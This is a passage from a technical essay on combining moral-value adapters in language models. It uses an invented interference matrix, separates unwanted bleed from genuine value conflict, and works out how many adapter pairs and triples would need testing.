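| D | 10 | 85 | 50 |
| V | 28 | 32 | 64 |
| U and D | 48 | 50 | 47 |
| U and V | 72 | 14 | 56 |
| D and V | 14 | 78 | 60 |
| U, D and V | 25 | 46 | 50 |

They give this matrix:

| Value measured | Add U | Add D | Add V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | +50 | −32 | −8 |
| Deontological | −35 | +55 | −7 |
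| Virtue | −8 | −4 | +4 |

U raises the utilitarian score by 50 points, but adding D removes 32 of them. Adding V instead removes 8. Adding U to V also lowers the virtue score by 8 points, but V alone had raised it by only 4. The same loss therefore leaves most of U's gain but puts the virtue score below the base model's.

An adapter's effect also depends on what it is added to. Adding D to the base model lowers the utilitarian score by 20 points, from 30 to 10, while adding it to U lowers the score by 32. The 20-point drop is an effect of D alone. Measuring it takes less work, since it requires only one model per adapter, and the result can be used to choose which pairs to examine first.

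Testing adapters in pairs can miss interference that appears only when all three are active. If the pairwise effects added up, the utilitarian score with all three adapters would be 80 − 32 − 8 = 40. In the invented data it is 25, which is 15 points lower.

Some published results already measure the side effects of training relative to the base model. *MoralReason*, for example, reports that utilitarian training lowered deontological and virtue scores. Each of these results comes from a single trained model, so they do not show how that model would combine with another.

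The scale can also distort an entry. The base model in Sun and colleagues' experiment already scored 4.24 out of 5 for agreeableness. Training for high agreeableness raised the score by only 0.45, whereas training for low agreeableness lowered it by 2.91. A matrix built only from the high versions would make agreeableness look much harder to change than it is. Entries are comparable only if they come from the same prompts in the same format. Zhu and colleagues found that the format alone could change how two adapters combined.

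### Bleed and conflict

A large negative entry can come from bleed, an unwanted change that a better combination of the adapters could avoid, or from real conflict, where the adapters require incompatible answers. For a question x, let Yᵢ(x) be the set of answers that meet adapter i's requirements. Adapters i and j conflict on x if Yᵢ(x) and Yⱼ(x) have no answer in common. Bleed occurs when the two sets share an answer but adding j still moves the model's answer out of Yᵢ(x).

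| Question | What U accepts | What D accepts | Result of combining them |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a person lie to protect somebody from harm? | Yes | No | Conflict, whatever the answer |
| May a person lie to cheat a neighbour out of their savings? | No | No | Bleed if the model stops saying no |
| What is the capital of Peru? | Lima | Lima | Bleed if the model begins to discuss duties |

Better geometry can reduce bleed but can't resolve a conflict. Suppose two adapters conflict on a share q of the test questions. On each of those questions, one answer can satisfy at most one of them. On the rest, it can satisfy both. If pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of questions on which the model satisfies each adapter, then

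pᵢ + pⱼ ≤ 2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q

If two adapters call for incompatible answers on a quarter of the questions, the shares of questions on which the model satisfies each adapter can add up to at most 1.75. The model could satisfy each adapter on 87.5% of questions, or one on all of them and the other on 75%. This limit applies even if the adapters are orthogonal, and also to a single adapter trained on both sets of values.

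Poole and Jahanbakhsh often found values in tension in personal advice, so real conflicts may be fairly common there. Not every tension is a conflict, because some answers respect both values. When values do conflict, somebody has to decide what the model should do. It could follow the user's choice, rank one value above the other, or explain both positions, although explaining both would not match the behaviour that developers trained into either U or D.

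The experiments on preferences and personality mostly avoid combining opposites. Jang and colleagues merged only one model from each pair of opposites, and Sun and colleagues used either the high or the low version of each trait. Shen and colleagues' router never selects opposite personas together, and their signed rule mostly subtracts the opposite adapter to strengthen the requested one. The results therefore give little evidence about what happens when an operator adds two opposed value adapters.

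A test can separate bleed from conflict by scoring three sets of questions separately: those on which both adapters accept the same answer, those that concern only one adapter, and those on which the two disagree. Losses on the first two sets are bleed. In the invented matrix, part of the −32 and −35 for U and D would be unavoidable if the test consisted mainly of questions like the one about the protective lie.

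### How many combinations need testing

N adapters form N(N − 1)/2 pairs and N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 triples. Three adapters are easy to test completely, but the number of combinations grows quickly with N. The table's second row uses the number of personas in *Open Character Training* (2025), which trained models from hand-written descriptions of a character, and the third uses the number of Schwartz's values.

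| Adapters | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 11 | 55 | 165 |
| 19 | 171 | 969 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

Suppose each value has a test of 200 questions. 100 adapters form 4,950 pairs, so testing every pair on its own two values takes 4,950 × 400 answers, or about 2 million. A pair might also disturb a third value that neither adapter was meant to change, so checking all 100 values for every pair would take 99 million answers. Testing every triple on only its own three values would take about 97 million.

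These figures assume one fixed strength for each adapter. If each adapter has three possible strengths, every pair has nine settings, so 4,950 pairs give 44,550 combinations.

With many adapters, chance results also become a problem. The matrix for 100 adapters has 9,900 entries off the diagonal. If no adapter affected any other and each entry had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the operator would still find about 495 apparent cases of interference. Repeating those tests with new questions would rule out most of them.

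Random sampling can show whether faulty pairs are common. If 299 randomly chosen pairs all pass, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all pairs are faulty. That still allows up to 49 faulty pairs among the 4,950, and the sample doesn't identify them. Pairs of adapters known to oppose each other, such as U and D, need their own tests.

Which combinations need testing depends on how the operator uses the adapters. If a router never activates more than two at once, triples don't need testing. If the operator swaps adapters so that only one is active at a time, simultaneous pairs don't need testing either, but if the key-value cache is kept when the adapter changes, the order matters, and 100 adapters have 9,900 possible switches. If all 100 are always active at fixed strengths, there is only one combination to test. If it fails, removing each adapter in turn takes another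 100 tests, and this can still miss the cause if two adapters each produce the same fault, because removing either one leaves the other active.
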